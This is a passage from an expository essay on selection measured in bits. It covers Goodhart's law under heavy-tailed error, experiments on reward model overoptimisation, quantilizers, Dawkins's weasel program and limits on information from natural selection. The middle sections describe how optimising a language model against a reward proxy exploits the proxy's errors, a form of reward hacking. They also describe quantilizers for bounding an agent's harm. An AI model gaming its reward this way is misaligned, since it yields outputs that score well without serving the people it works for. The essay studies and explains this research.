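| 1 in 5,000 | 12.3 | 50% | 1.98 |
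| 1 in 10,000 | 13.3 | 100% | 0 |

A 13-bit filter selects only candidates whose scores were raised by a slip. A stricter filter would select better candidates again, because all slips are the same size, so differences in score among these candidates reflect ability. Heavy-tailed error prevents this recovery, since there is always a larger slip. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential, as in a power law.

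Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved conditions under which the gain vanishes. They take a score that is the sum of a target and an independent error, keep everything that scores above a threshold t, and let t rise without limit. The average target falls back to the average of the unselected pool if

- the target has a finite mean;
- the error is "subexponential", which means that two independent errors add up to more than some very high level about twice as often as one error exceeds it alone, so that a huge total nearly always comes from a single huge error;
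- the target's tail is lighter than the error's by more than a factor of t. Formally, t^p × P(target > t) / P(error > t) goes to zero for some p greater than 1.

They also proved a result in the other direction, that the average target rises without limit if the target has a finite mean and no upper limit, and P(error > t + 1) / P(error > t) goes to zero as t grows. Normal error meets this last condition, but exponential error doesn't, because the ratio stays constant.

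Limiting the KL divergence from the baseline doesn't remove the danger. Suppose scores start at 1 and the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³, which makes the average 1.5. Scores above a million average 1.5 million, so raising their probability from 10^(−18) to one in 100,000 lifts the overall average to 16.5, with a KL divergence of only about 0.0004 bits. Kwa and colleagues proved that the average of any heavy-tailed score can be raised in this way. A light-tailed target hardly changes at so small a divergence, so almost all of the improvement is error. They add that this is only one of many ways to get a high score, and that a real training process may well find another.

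The KL divergence does not reflect the change because it averages the logarithms of the probability ratios. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratios themselves (and subtracts 1), and in this example it is about 100 million. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) mentions a proposal to limit over-optimisation by penalising the chi-squared divergence instead.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked through several pairs of distributions and distinguished a weak law, where further selection is useless, from a strong one, where it does harm. When the target is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the average target rises to a plateau. When the error follows a power law, the average rises and then falls back to 0.5, its value without selection. This happens in their illustration even though the proxy's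 correlation with the target is above 0.99.

The decline occurs because errors that follow a power law tend to overshoot. A candidate with a low target needs a larger error to reach a given score, and the larger the required error, the further the actual error typically exceeds it. Among candidates who clear a high threshold, those with lower targets therefore tend to have higher scores. Raising the threshold further removes a larger share of the good candidates than of the poor ones, until the survivors are no better than the unselected pool.

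Strong selection works very well if the target has a heavier tail than the error, because an extreme score then almost always reflects an extreme target. This may be the case when someone is looking for the most valuable of many inventions.

### When the error depends on the target

Except for the result about KL divergence, the theorems above assume that the error is independent of the target. Kwa and colleagues show how much this assumption matters with a counterexample in which the target is normal. The filter measures candidates exactly unless they are within one standard deviation of the mean, where scores have a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of the target, yet about 97% of the candidates who score 3 or more come from this middle group. The average target among everyone who scores 3 or more is 0.34, compared with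 0.74 among everyone who scores 1 or more.

The paper gives 0 as the limit of the average target as the threshold rises. The limit should be 1, because the mismeasured candidates at the upper edge of the middle group need the smallest measurement error to pass. The counterexample still holds, since no amount of selection raises the average target above one standard deviation.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied dependence between target and error more systematically. If the two are jointly normal and the target varies more than the error, the average target keeps rising in proportion to the threshold. They call this case benign because the target rises even though the correlation between score and target among the survivors fades to zero. In their second case, large errors occur mainly where the target is small, and selection drives the target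 down to its minimum. In these examples, a lighter tail makes the target fall faster, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the case where target and error are independent.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a score whose error has the same mean and variance at every level of the target, but a heavier tail where the target is worse. Selecting more strongly on that score pushes the average target value of the selected candidates towards minus infinity. Checking that a score is unbiased and equally precise for good and bad candidates would not reveal the problem.

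Another simulation modelled a simple recommendation program whose users gradually come to prefer whatever they have already seen. The proxy underestimated this drift but had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. Among 100,000 versions of the program, the one with the highest proxy score had a true satisfaction score of 986, while the highest true score was 56,539.

### Experiments with reward models

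Researchers can measure these effects by training language models on human preferences. Developers train a reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and then optimise the language model to score well on it. The reward model is a proxy for the target, people's real preferences.

Asking people to judge enough answers to trace the whole curve would be very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced them with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

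They compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the language model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, in nats, these curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using searches with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results they found with n up to 60,000.

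Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could take more optimisation before the gold score fell. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. The two methods' curves were much more alike when compared by proxy score. A KL budget that suits one method may therefore be quite wrong for another.

The αd term is roughly what the correlation formula predicts, because for normally distributed scores the distance gained grows as the square root of the KL divergence. The formula doesn't explain the decline, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

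Kwa and colleagues asked whether heavy tails might be responsible. They tested two public reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that one of the models would wrongly score highly, but the best text they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time required 13 nats and raised the average score by only about 0.02. Their theorem implies that light-tailed, independent error shouldn't cause a decline, so they suspect that error and target are dependent. They could not rule out that OpenAI's models had heavier tails than these two.

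*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. But a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the evidence for that particular formula is weak.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If the gold scores of possible answers are independent normal draws, the gain in standard deviations is at most

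√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

Here K is the KL divergence in nats, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given question. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data give no information about any others. No proxy can do better than picking the best relevant answer among those 2M, so the data limit selection in the same way as a pool of limited size.

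The researchers tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that best-of-n reached grew roughly as √(ln M). For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for a curve proportional to ln M and 80% for one proportional to √M. The pattern held when the researchers added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels. The formula puts an upper limit on the gain but does not by itself predict a decline. The judge was a model, as in the 2022 experiment, so neither experiment measures the gap between a gold model's ratings and what people really want.

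### How much pressure a proxy can bear

When to stop selecting depends on the distributions of the target and the error, as well as on the correlation between proxy and target. For a bounded target and power-law error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest keeping a share of candidates no smaller than √(1/r² − 1). At a correlation of 0.9, that means keeping at least the top 48% or so. At 0.99, it means keeping at least the top 14% or so, which is 2.8 bits of selection. Selecting the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995. But with normal error, their formula allows about 35 bits at r = 0.99 before the proxy loses much of its value among the survivors. When target and error both followed power laws, selection did no harm until about 22 bits, even though the error had the heavier tail.

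Under Aouad and colleagues' rule, the KL divergence should grow roughly as ln(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of answers relevant to a given question. Each doubling of the comparisons therefore supports one more bit. With 300,000 comparisons, the cap on the gain stops rising at about 19 bits if every answer is relevant to every question, and at about 9 bits if one in 1,000 is. Developers don't know p, so in practice they would still have to check part of the output against a better judge and stop optimising when the judge's ratings level off.

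Improving the proxy often takes less effort than selecting more strictly. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several proxies for the same target. Averaging four tests that each correlate at 0.5 with the target and have independent normal errors raises the correlation to 0.76. The top one in 1,000 then average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on the target, instead of 1.7. To match that with a single test, the selector would have to keep only the top one in two million.

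A selector who knows nothing about the error's shape can limit the damage by choosing at random from the top fraction q of the baseline instead of taking the best option. Jessica Taylor calls an agent that does this a quantilizer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her paper, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

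A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as the baseline does, so if harm can't be negative, its expected harm is at most 1/q times the baseline's. The clerk's slips are a worst case because every slip lands at the very top. Keeping the top 1% raises their share from one in 10,000 to 1%, the most the bound allows, and a random choice from that group still averages 2.64 standard deviations above the mean on the target. Best-of-n with n = 1/q gives the same guarantee, but by Taylor's theorem on quantilizers its average score is no higher.

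The strength of the guarantee depends on the baseline. If a baseline action causes a disaster one time in a million, choosing at random from the top 1% keeps the risk to at most one in 10,000. But if a useful plan turns up only once in a billion baseline actions, the agent needs about 30 bits of selection to find it, and that much selection also raises the limit on harm by a factor of a billion.

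Repeated decisions also weaken the guarantee. An agent that makes ten choices, each from the top 1%, can make a particular sequence of ten actions 10^20 times as likely as before. To keep that factor at 100, it would have to choose from the top 63% each time, or only two-thirds of a bit per decision.

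## Selection repeated over many rounds

Ten successive filters that each keep one candidate in 100 supply 66 bits of selection, twice as many as it takes to pick one person out of everyone alive. Many weak filters can reach an outcome that no single filter could if they measure the right thing, but repeating the selection multiplies the damage if they don't. Unless new candidates appear along the way, the first filter also needs a pool of about 10^20 candidates.

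### New candidates between rounds

In *The Nature of Selection*, Price (1995) distinguishes two meanings of "selection". Subset selection means choosing items from an existing set, such as seven apples out of twelve. In Darwinian selection, some parents leave more offspring than others, and the offspring are new individuals that can differ from every parent.

Price found that one equation covers both cases:

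change in average x = Cov(w, x) / average w

Here x is a quality of each original member, w is how many copies or offspring of it remain afterwards, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how much x and w rise and fall together. Suppose three plants have heights of 1, 2 and 3. Throwing out the shortest (w = 0, 1, 1) raises the average from 2 to 2.5. If the plants instead leave 0, 1 and 2 offspring of their own height, the average rises to 2.67. The equation gives both results. Further picking from the original plants can never raise the average above 3, but offspring vary, so some may be taller than 3, and the next round can start from those.

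Selection uses up the variation it depends on, so Price concluded that selection in many stages needs a process that keeps producing new variation. He added that when selection is weak, the same process erodes the order built up in earlier rounds.

*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) illustrates selection without new variation with a cylinder containing a series of ever finer meshes. Only the smallest of the beads poured in at the top reach the bottom. The meshes only sort a fixed collection, although the process looks like cumulative selection. ESA's search for astronauts also sorted a fixed pool. Its 22,523 applicants could have supplied at most 14.5 bits, however many stages ESA had added, because by then only one person would have been left.

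According to Arthur, cumulative selection requires random variation, states that differ in how long they last, and enough continuity for each state to resemble recent ones. Selection can be cumulative without a population, as in a single combination lock where each wheel spins at random and stops once it shows the right letter.

### Dawkins's phrase

In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins illustrated cumulative selection with a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. The line has 28 characters, including spaces, and each can be any of 27 symbols. Someone typing at random has a chance of about one in 10^40 of producing it, so pinning it down takes 28 × 4.755, or about 133, bits of selection. More typists would hardly help. By Arthur's calculation, a billion searchers who each make a billion random guesses can expect to find a sequence of only about 12 letters.

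Dawkins's program starts with a random string. In each round it makes copies of the string with occasional random errors and keeps the copy that matches the target in the most places. That copy becomes the parent for the next round.

Suppose the program makes 100 copies per round and keeps one. This can't make any outcome more than 100 times as likely, so each round supplies at most log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. At that rate, 133 bits take about 20 rounds.

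To prove that the limits add up in this way, compare the program with one that makes a single copy per round and always keeps it. Consider any particular history, meaning a starting phrase and the phrase kept in each later round. Each step in that history is at most 100 times as likely with selection as without it, since the selecting program chooses among 100 copies of the same parent. Over T rounds, the whole history is therefore at most 100^T times as likely. Adding up all the histories that end at the target gives

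P(target after T rounds) ≤ 100^T × P(target after T rounds without selection) = 100^T / 27^28

The last step holds because a phrase that starts out random and picks up random errors stays random. The chance of reaching the target is below 1% within 19 rounds and at most about 84% within 20. These limits hold however the program chooses among the copies, as long as the copying errors don't depend on the target.

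At 100 copies per round, twenty rounds produce only 2,000 copies. If the program had bred from every copy instead of one per round, the twentieth generation would have had 100^20 = 10^40 members, nearly as many as there are possible phrases. Because the program follows only one line of descent, it never has to produce the rest.

### Why real runs take longer

According to Elsberry's *The “Weasel” Saga*, Dawkins reported runs of 43, 64 and 41 rounds but did not give the number of copies or the error rate. Reaching the target takes 133 bits, so these runs averaged between 2.1 and 3.2 bits per round. By the bound, eight copies per round would give at most about a one in 1,000 chance of finishing within 41 rounds, so Dawkins almost certainly used more than eight. If he used 100, his runs took two to three times the minimum number of rounds.

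Elsberry wrote a version with 250 copies per round, in which each character has a 1 in 27 chance of being replaced by a random symbol. Its minimum is 17 rounds, but a sample run took 41. In that run, 20 of the 28 characters were correct after 18 rounds, and the last eight took another 23.

Each correct character is worth 4.75 bits, so a program with 100 copies would have to gain 1.4 characters every round to finish in 20 rounds. It falls short partly because many copies match the target equally well, and choosing among them at random adds no information. *OneMax in Black-Box Models with Several Restrictions* (2015), a mathematical study of similar searches, likewise notes that a search gets the full amount of information from a round only if no candidates tie.

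Copying errors also undo earlier successes. If C characters are right and each character has a probability μ of being replaced, Elsberry's formula for the average change in C from parent to copy simplifies to

μ × (28/27 − C)

As soon as two characters are right, the average copy is worse than its parent. With 20 right and μ = 1/27, the average copy loses 0.7 correct characters, and the filter has to make up this loss before the program can progress. Improvements also become rare near the end. When one character is still wrong, only about one copy in 1,900 corrects it without spoiling another, so a round of 100 copies succeeds about 5% of the time and a round of 250 about 12%.

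A program can protect its gains by letting the parent compete with its copies. The limit for a round with n copies is then log₂(n + 1) bits, so one copy supplies up to 1 bit and 100 copies supply up to 6.66. Because running 100 times as many tests in a round raises the limit less than sevenfold, many weak rounds can achieve the same amount of selection with fewer tests than a few strict ones.

A search can be faster still if each round shows which characters are right, not just which copy is best. In *There's plenty of time for evolution*, Wilf and Ewens (2010) model a search that keeps the right characters and replaces only the wrong ones in each round. Their formula gives an average of 104 rounds for Dawkins's phrase, with one guess per round. Arthur also considers a harder version, in which a character counts only if all those to its left are already right. His formula gives 729 rounds.

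| Search for the phrase | Rounds | Phrases tested |
|---|---|---|
| Blind guessing | – | about 10^40 |
| Best of 100 copies, minimum | 20 | 2,000 |
| Elsberry's run, best of 250 copies | 41 | 10,250 |
| Right characters fixed, in any order | 104 | 104 |
| Right characters fixed, from left to right only | 729 | 729 |

### When there is no partial credit

All the fast searches in the table depend on credit for partial success. A random 28-character password drawn from the same symbols also has 133 bits, but a login page shows only whether the whole password is right. A guess with 27 right characters gets the same result as one with none. All 100 copies tie, so each round's choice is random and the search again takes something like 10^40 guesses. If the page showed how many characters were right, an intruder could find the password one character at a time, with at most 27 tries for each, or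 756 in all.

*Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (2014) examines a biological model of this kind by Hinton and Nowlan, in which only one of 2^20 (about a million) possible genotypes is correct. Each of the model's 1,000 organisms can make up to 1,000 guesses in its lifetime, so a generation can make about as many guesses as there are genotypes. By the paper's calculation, testing 100,000 genotypes per generation without learning does about as well. Both methods need more than the few thousand tests that were enough to find Dawkins's much longer phrase.

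The search must also keep most of its gains. Arthur considers a single phrase whose wrong characters change in every round, and calculates how often the right ones can change before the search becomes effectively random. For a phrase of 28 characters, each with 27 possible symbols, the limit is about once in 700 rounds.

Finally, selection needs a path of small steps to the target. Arthur uses Lewis Carroll's word ladders, in which a player changes one letter at a time and every step must be a real word. HEAD can become TAIL through HEAL, TEAL, TELL and TALL. This takes five steps although only four letters differ, because the third letter has to change twice. TELL matches TAIL in only two positions, the same as TEAL, so a filter that required an improvement at every step would reject it. Some pairs of words may have no ladder between them.

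### Is the answer built in?

Dawkins had to write the target phrase into his program, and critics object that this covertly introduces intelligence. TalkOrigins' *Claim CF011.1*, an entry in an archive of replies to creationist arguments, traces the complaint to a 1998 article by Werner Gitt and Carl Wieland. It replies that Dawkins meant to show the difference between cumulative and single-step selection, not to simulate evolution as a whole. Dawkins warned in the book that evolution has no long-term target. Arthur adds that the example works backwards from a known result to find how long it would take to reach something so unlikely from a simple beginning.

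The critics are right that all the program's information about the phrase comes from the scoring rule, since the copying errors are random. But random guessing checks against the same built-in phrase and still takes about 10^40 tries. The program needs far fewer because its score rewards partial matches. It is fair to ask whether nature also rewards partly formed eyes and wings, but the program can't show whether it does. Biologists have to show that those intermediate forms were useful too.

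### Selection by parts

Besides adding rounds, a searcher can choose the parts of a candidate separately, as the coach did with the relay runners. The advantage grows with the number of parts. If 100 string quartets apply for an engagement, the manager can hire the best quartet, or can hire the best player for each of the four seats, even if they come from different quartets.

Assume that a quartet's quality is the sum of k = 4 independent, normally distributed parts that vary equally. If the whole has a standard deviation of 1, each part has a variance of 1/k and so a standard deviation of 1/√k. Let g be the average of the best of n draws from a normal distribution, in standard deviations. Taking the best of n for one part then raises the total by g/√k, and doing so for all k parts raises it by

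k × g/√k = √k × g

For n = 100, g is 2.5, so the best existing quartet averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, a level that about one quartet in 160 reaches. After hearing the same 400 musicians, the manager can instead assemble a quartet from 100 million possible combinations. It averages 5.0 standard deviations above the mean, a level that only one quartet in 3.5 million reaches.

*The power of selection* also covers less ideal cases. If one of two parts accounts for two-thirds of the variance and the other for one-third, taking the best of 100 for each gives 3.50 standard deviations, close to the 3.55 for equal halves. If the searcher can select for only one of two equal halves and must leave the other to chance, the gain falls to 1.8.

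When selection acts separately on each of many parts, the result can be far beyond anything a realistic pool would contain. Getting all heads in 1,024 fair tosses is 32 standard deviations above the mean and takes 1,024 bits of selection. Someone who tosses each coin twice and keeps the better result will get 768 heads on average, which is 16 standard deviations above the mean, using only 2,048 tosses.

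The √k rule depends on the quality of the whole being the sum of the quality of its parts. Four excellent players who have never met may well sound worse than a good quartet that has played together for years. In that case, the manager would have to judge whole quartets instead of individual players.

### Selecting people or training them

Someone who is good at mathematics can learn to write well, but selection alone requires finding an applicant who can already do both. Wentworth's *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling* argues that training therefore takes less effort than selection when a project needs many skills. Each extra independent skill multiplies the length of the search but only adds to the training time.

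Suppose a project needs someone in the top 1/32 for each of several independent skills. A one-hour test covers all the skills, while training one person to that level takes 1,000 hours per skill.

| Skills needed | Hours of testing to find one person | Hours of training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 32,768 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 1,048,576 | 4,000 |

The hours are invented, but whatever the figures, if the skills are independent and training works, training eventually takes less time than selection as the number of skills grows. If the skills overlap strongly, as in the earlier example of tests correlated at 0.5, selection remains practical for many more skills.

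Price counted trial-and-error learning as selection too, because a learner tries things and keeps what works. On that view, training is cumulative selection within one person, and like Dawkins's program it needs a score. Wentworth suspects this is one reason schools and companies mostly select people rather than train them. Training people systematically requires a test that shows whether the training is working. But an institution with such a test can use it to pick people who already pass, which is probably cheaper as long as it doesn't need too many bits of selection.

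Wentworth also thinks that most institutions don't need extremely rare people. Most jobs involve using known methods about as well as others in the field, and a large field has plenty of people who can. Selection fails on problems that nobody understands well, where a project may need many unrelated skills at once. He admits that few institutions know how to train people for such work, so he is partly just hoping that training would be inexpensive.

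A reader who reviewed the essay had a similar doubt. The reviewer thought that programmes meant to teach better reasoning seemed to have worked mostly by selection, at least at producing great researchers. But about half of what the reviewer learned at a trade school had been real training. The reviewer suggests selecting for the one quality that is hard to teach and training people in the rest. In the example with three skills, that would take about 32 hours of testing and 2,000 hours of training, while selection alone would take nearly 33,000 hours of testing.

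## How much information natural selection supplies

Natural selection gets its information from differences in how many offspring organisms leave, whereas Dawkins's program got it from a scoring rule he wrote. Since the 1950s, biologists have tried to estimate how many bits selection adds to a species in each generation, and how many it can preserve while copying errors damage the genes. Estimates of the gain range from a fraction of a bit to thousands of bits per year or per generation, partly because biologists count different things.

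### The price of replacing a gene

In 1957 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane asked what burden a population bears while a better allele (version of a gene) replaces an older one. While some members still have the old allele, average fitness (the expected number of surviving offspring) is lower than it would be if everyone had the better one. The shortfall, as a fraction of that higher fitness, is the genetic load.

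The essay *Selection As Noisy Channel* derives Haldane's result for a simple model. If the better allele raises fitness by a small share s, and a share p of the population has it, the load is about s(1 − p) in that generation. The allele's share meanwhile grows by about s·p(1 − p). Dividing one by the other, the population pays a load of 1/p for each unit by which the share grows. Adding this up from the starting share p₀ to 1 gives

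total load = ln(1/p₀) nats

The total load does not depend on the advantage s, because a stronger advantage imposes more load per generation but takes fewer generations to spread. An allele that starts in one member out of 10,000 requires a total load of 9.2 nats, or 13.3 bits, which is also the surprisal of picking a carrier at random. If a population could bear a load of 10% per generation, and had to bear the load of each replacement separately, every replacement would take at least 92 generations.

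Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, calculated how fast selection accumulates genetic information. He defined this information as the surprisal of a genetic make-up arising by chance, and showed that it accumulates in proportion to the load from replacing alleles. He used a theoretical "principle of minimum genetic load" to put that load at 0.199 nats, or 0.29 bits, per generation. He estimated that around 10⁸ bits had accumulated in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period, which implies about 350 million generations of a year and a half each.

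### A limit of about one bit

*A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022), a postscript to Worden's 1995 paper of the same name, restates a limit based on the phenotype (everything observable about an organism, including its behaviour) instead of genes. A species in which everyone has blue eyes has one more bit of what Worden calls genetic information in the phenotype than a species in which half have blue eyes and half have brown. Halving the spread of body weights, from 10 kg either side of the average to 5 kg, also counts as one bit.

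If couples have N offspring on average, Worden's limit on the long-run gain is

log₂(N/2) bits per generation

Two of the N offspring replace their parents, so the limit is the surprisal of surviving, which is 1 bit for four offspring and 3 bits for sixteen. The limit applies to the species as a whole, so bits used for the immune system are not available for the brain. Worden devotes most of the 1995 paper to arguing that the limit still holds under sexual reproduction, though he concedes that the mathematics was not rigorous. He also allows short-term exceptions. For example, if moles lost their eyes but kept the genes for making them, their descendants could regain the eyes, and all the information in them, within a few generations.

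### Twenty-five megabytes

Selection also has to repair genetic damage. Yudkowsky (2007) tried to calculate how much genetic information a species can maintain in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. He started from the same kind of limit. If two parents have 16 children and two survive, selection keeps one in eight, which is 3 bits. He estimated about 1 bit for mammals.

He then applied an older principle, "one mutation, one death". A mutation that always kills disappears with its first carrier, while one that kills one in 10,000 carriers spreads to about 10,000 carriers before it causes a death. Each harmful mutation, severe or mild, therefore causes about one death on average, so preserving a gene of minor importance takes as much selection as preserving a vital one. The resulting loss of fitness is called the mutation load, and on this reasoning it depends on how often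 mutations arise, not on how harmful they are.

Mammals miscopy about one DNA base in 10⁸ per generation. If L bases matter, each offspring has L/10⁸ new harmful mutations on average. A species that loses half its offspring to selection can sustain about one death per survivor, so L can't be much more than 10⁸. Each base is one of four letters and holds 2 bits, so 10⁸ bases hold 200 million bits, or 25 megabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, so Yudkowsky concluded that nearly all the DNA that looks like junk is junk.

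A commenter objected that Yudkowsky was mixing two senses of information. A gene can be copied and then altered, for example, so the number of useful bases can exceed the number of bits that selection has supplied. Yudkowsky agreed that the speed limit therefore doesn't apply to the amount of useful DNA. But every useful base is still subject to copying errors, so he thought the 25-megabyte limit on how much useful DNA selection can maintain still held.

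He then tested the argument with a short computer program. It shuffled the parents' genes at random, gave each couple four children and kept the better half of the population. The program did not reproduce his limit. Wei Dai, who rewrote it, reported that the amount of information a population could sustain grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate. If this held in nature, the whole human genome could be meaningful. Yudkowsky added a warning to the essay advising readers not to cite his calculation, though he still thought evolution had some limit of this kind.

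### One death, many mutations

According to a summary of the discussion on the forum LessWrong, the error is to assume that each death removes only one mutation. Removing a mutation may require a death, but the same death can remove many mutations, because the organisms most likely to die carry more of them than average.

Suppose a genome has 90,000 sites, each with a right and a wrong version, and copying flips each site with probability 1/1,000. Suppose 10% of the sites are wrong, and the fitter half of each generation survives. If removing each mutation took one death, selection could maintain only about 1,000 sites.

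1. Random mating shuffles the genomes, so errors at different sites are nearly independent. The number of errors per genome then follows a bell curve with a mean of 9,000 and a standard deviation of √(90,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 90.
2. The better half of a bell curve averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. Survivors therefore have 72 fewer errors than the average offspring.
3. Copying breaks 81 of the right sites and happens to repair 9 of the wrong ones, which adds 72 errors.

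The gain and the loss balance, so the population can stay at 90% right indefinitely. Each offspring brings 72 additional errors through mutation and half of the offspring die, so each death offsets 144 errors.

The spread of errors grows as the square root of the number of sites, while the number of new errors grows in proportion to it. If the mutation rate halves, the genome can therefore be four times as long, which is the inverse-square rule that Wei Dai found. With 360,000 sites, the standard deviation is 180, the survivors have 144 fewer errors than average, and copying adds 144 new ones, so the two again balance. At a mutation rate of one in 10⁸, the rule would allow around 10¹⁵ sites, far more than any mammal has.

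The calculation assumes a large population, random mating, a perfect cull and errors that do equal harm. It also depends on the shuffling. If all offspring were copies of one parent, they would differ only in their new mutations, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. The best of 500 such copies would have about 29 fewer errors than average, not enough to offset the 72 that copying adds.

### Messages written in flies

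*Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel* (Watkins, 2008) analyses the same effect using Shannon's theory. In its thought experiment, Alice is in prison and can communicate with Bob only by breeding fruit flies. She chooses which flies reproduce over many generations and then releases them. Bob catches one, reads its genome and decodes the message. He may catch only one because every member of a species carries the instructions for making itself, and because Alice could otherwise encode a message in the mixture of flies. The most information Alice can reliably send is the channel capacity, which limits how much information selection can store in a single genome.

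In Watkins's model, Alice picks an ideal genome of L sites, each with two possible values, and always breeds from the half of the flies that match it best. If the genome is short, she can keep most of the selected flies identical to the ideal. This works as long as more than half of the offspring have no new mutation, so L must be less than (ln 2)/u, where u is the mutation rate per site. With u = 1/1,000, she can store 693 bits.

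A much longer genome holds more, although selection then barely influences any one site. Each site is right only slightly more than half the time, but there are so many of them that the total approaches

0.115/u² bits

or about 115,000 bits at the same mutation rate. The message works like an error-correcting code, which spreads each part of a text over many unreliable symbols. The population has to have more than about 1/(4u) members, or 250 in this case. Without sex, the capacity is only of order (log N)/u for a population of N, so adding members hardly helps.

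Watkins's short-genome case also shows that Yudkowsky's limit is roughly correct for DNA in which every letter matters. With u at one in 10⁸, selection can keep about 69 million bases, or 17 megabytes, exactly right. The limit doesn't hold for instructions that still work when many letters are wrong, and Watkins says nobody knows whether such genetic codes tend to evolve.

### MacKay's faster rate

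In 1999 the physicist David MacKay used the square-root effect to calculate how fast a population can improve. In his model, which Worden describes in detail, a genome has G sites and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles each generation and the better half survives. Random genomes have G/2 good sites on average, with a standard deviation of √G/2, so the first survivors have about 0.4√G more good sites than average, or 4,000 more if G is 10⁸. Recombination, the mixing of the parents' genes, largely restores the spread, so the next generation can make a similar gain. MacKay concluded that a population gains on the order of √G bits per generation with recombination, compared with about 1 bit from mutation alone.

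However, 4,000 extra good sites amount to only 0.46 bits in Shannon's sense, not 4,000. They raise each site's chance of being good from 50% to 50.004%, and 0.46 bits is the total KL divergence from a fair coin over all 10⁸ sites. The divergence grows as the square of the shift, so after a hundred rounds, when the shift is a hundred times as large, the divergence is 10,000 times as large.

| Rounds of keeping the better half | Bits per genome, with full shuffling | Bits per genome, without shuffling or mutation |
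|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 3 |
| 10 | 46 | 10 |
| 100 | 4,600 | 100 |

Shuffling loses about half a bit in the first round because it breaks up the genomes that selection picked, but it is ahead from the third round on. The right-hand column assumes an unlimited pool, since halving a pool 100 times without new variation requires at least 2¹⁰⁰ organisms. With full shuffling, getting all 10⁸ sites right would take roughly 20,000 generations, an average of about 5,000 bits per generation. So MacKay's √G describes the long run fairly well under his assumptions, even though the first generation supplies less than one bit.

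### Do improvements have to wait for each other?

Worden rejects those assumptions as too unrealistic to apply to any living species. Whether a protein works depends on how it folds, and folding is nothing like a sum of separate contributions from DNA bases. In a chain of chemical reactions each enzyme has to work, so fitness is more like a product, which is zero if any factor is zero. He also objects that MacKay never defined information in terms of the phenotype.

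A cull of the worse half removes the same organisms whether fitness effects multiply or add. If each good site multiplies fitness by 1.01, the organisms with the most good sites are still the fittest. Worden's objection is stronger where a site is good in one genome and bad in another, because recombination then breaks up combinations that worked. Such sites are surely common within a protein. But many small genetic differences often contribute to the same trait, and adding up their effects may then be a reasonable approximation.

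In Worden's example, a new organ takes 40 bits and raises fitness by 20%. Since 40 bits will almost never arise at once, the organ evolves in ten stages of 4 bits, each worth 2%. At the start of a stage, one organism in 16 has the right variant by chance, and with a 2% advantage the variant takes about 130 generations to spread to half the population. Ten stages in a row take about 1,300 generations, so the organ evolves at about 0.03 bits per generation. Worden says he can't think of a way for sex to speed this up.

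If the ten changes are useful independently of each other, sex raises the rate to 0.3 bits per generation, because all ten can spread at once. A thousand such changes spreading together would supply about 30 bits per generation, and fitness would need a standard deviation of only 15% to 32% across the population. Haldane's method, which counts the selective deaths for each replacement separately, would make this seem to require impossibly many deaths. But it compares everyone with an ideal organism that has all thousand improvements, and nobody has to compete with such an organism because none exists.

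Worden's slower rate is plausible for an organ whose parts are useless until earlier parts are in place. He applies it to the human brain, and thinks that at most a few per cent of the brain's design can have arisen in the last two million years, so language must rest mainly on older abilities. That conclusion depends on how many of the changes had to happen in sequence.

### Comparing evolution with and without selection

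*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) defines genetic information in a way that makes these models comparable. The definition compares the results of running evolution many times under identical conditions with the results of doing the same without selection. Evolution without selection is called neutral, and chance alone decides which alleles spread. The information is the KL divergence of the results with selection from the neutral results. If selection fixes n DNA bases and leaves the others to chance, it has supplied 2n bits.

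They measure this at three levels:

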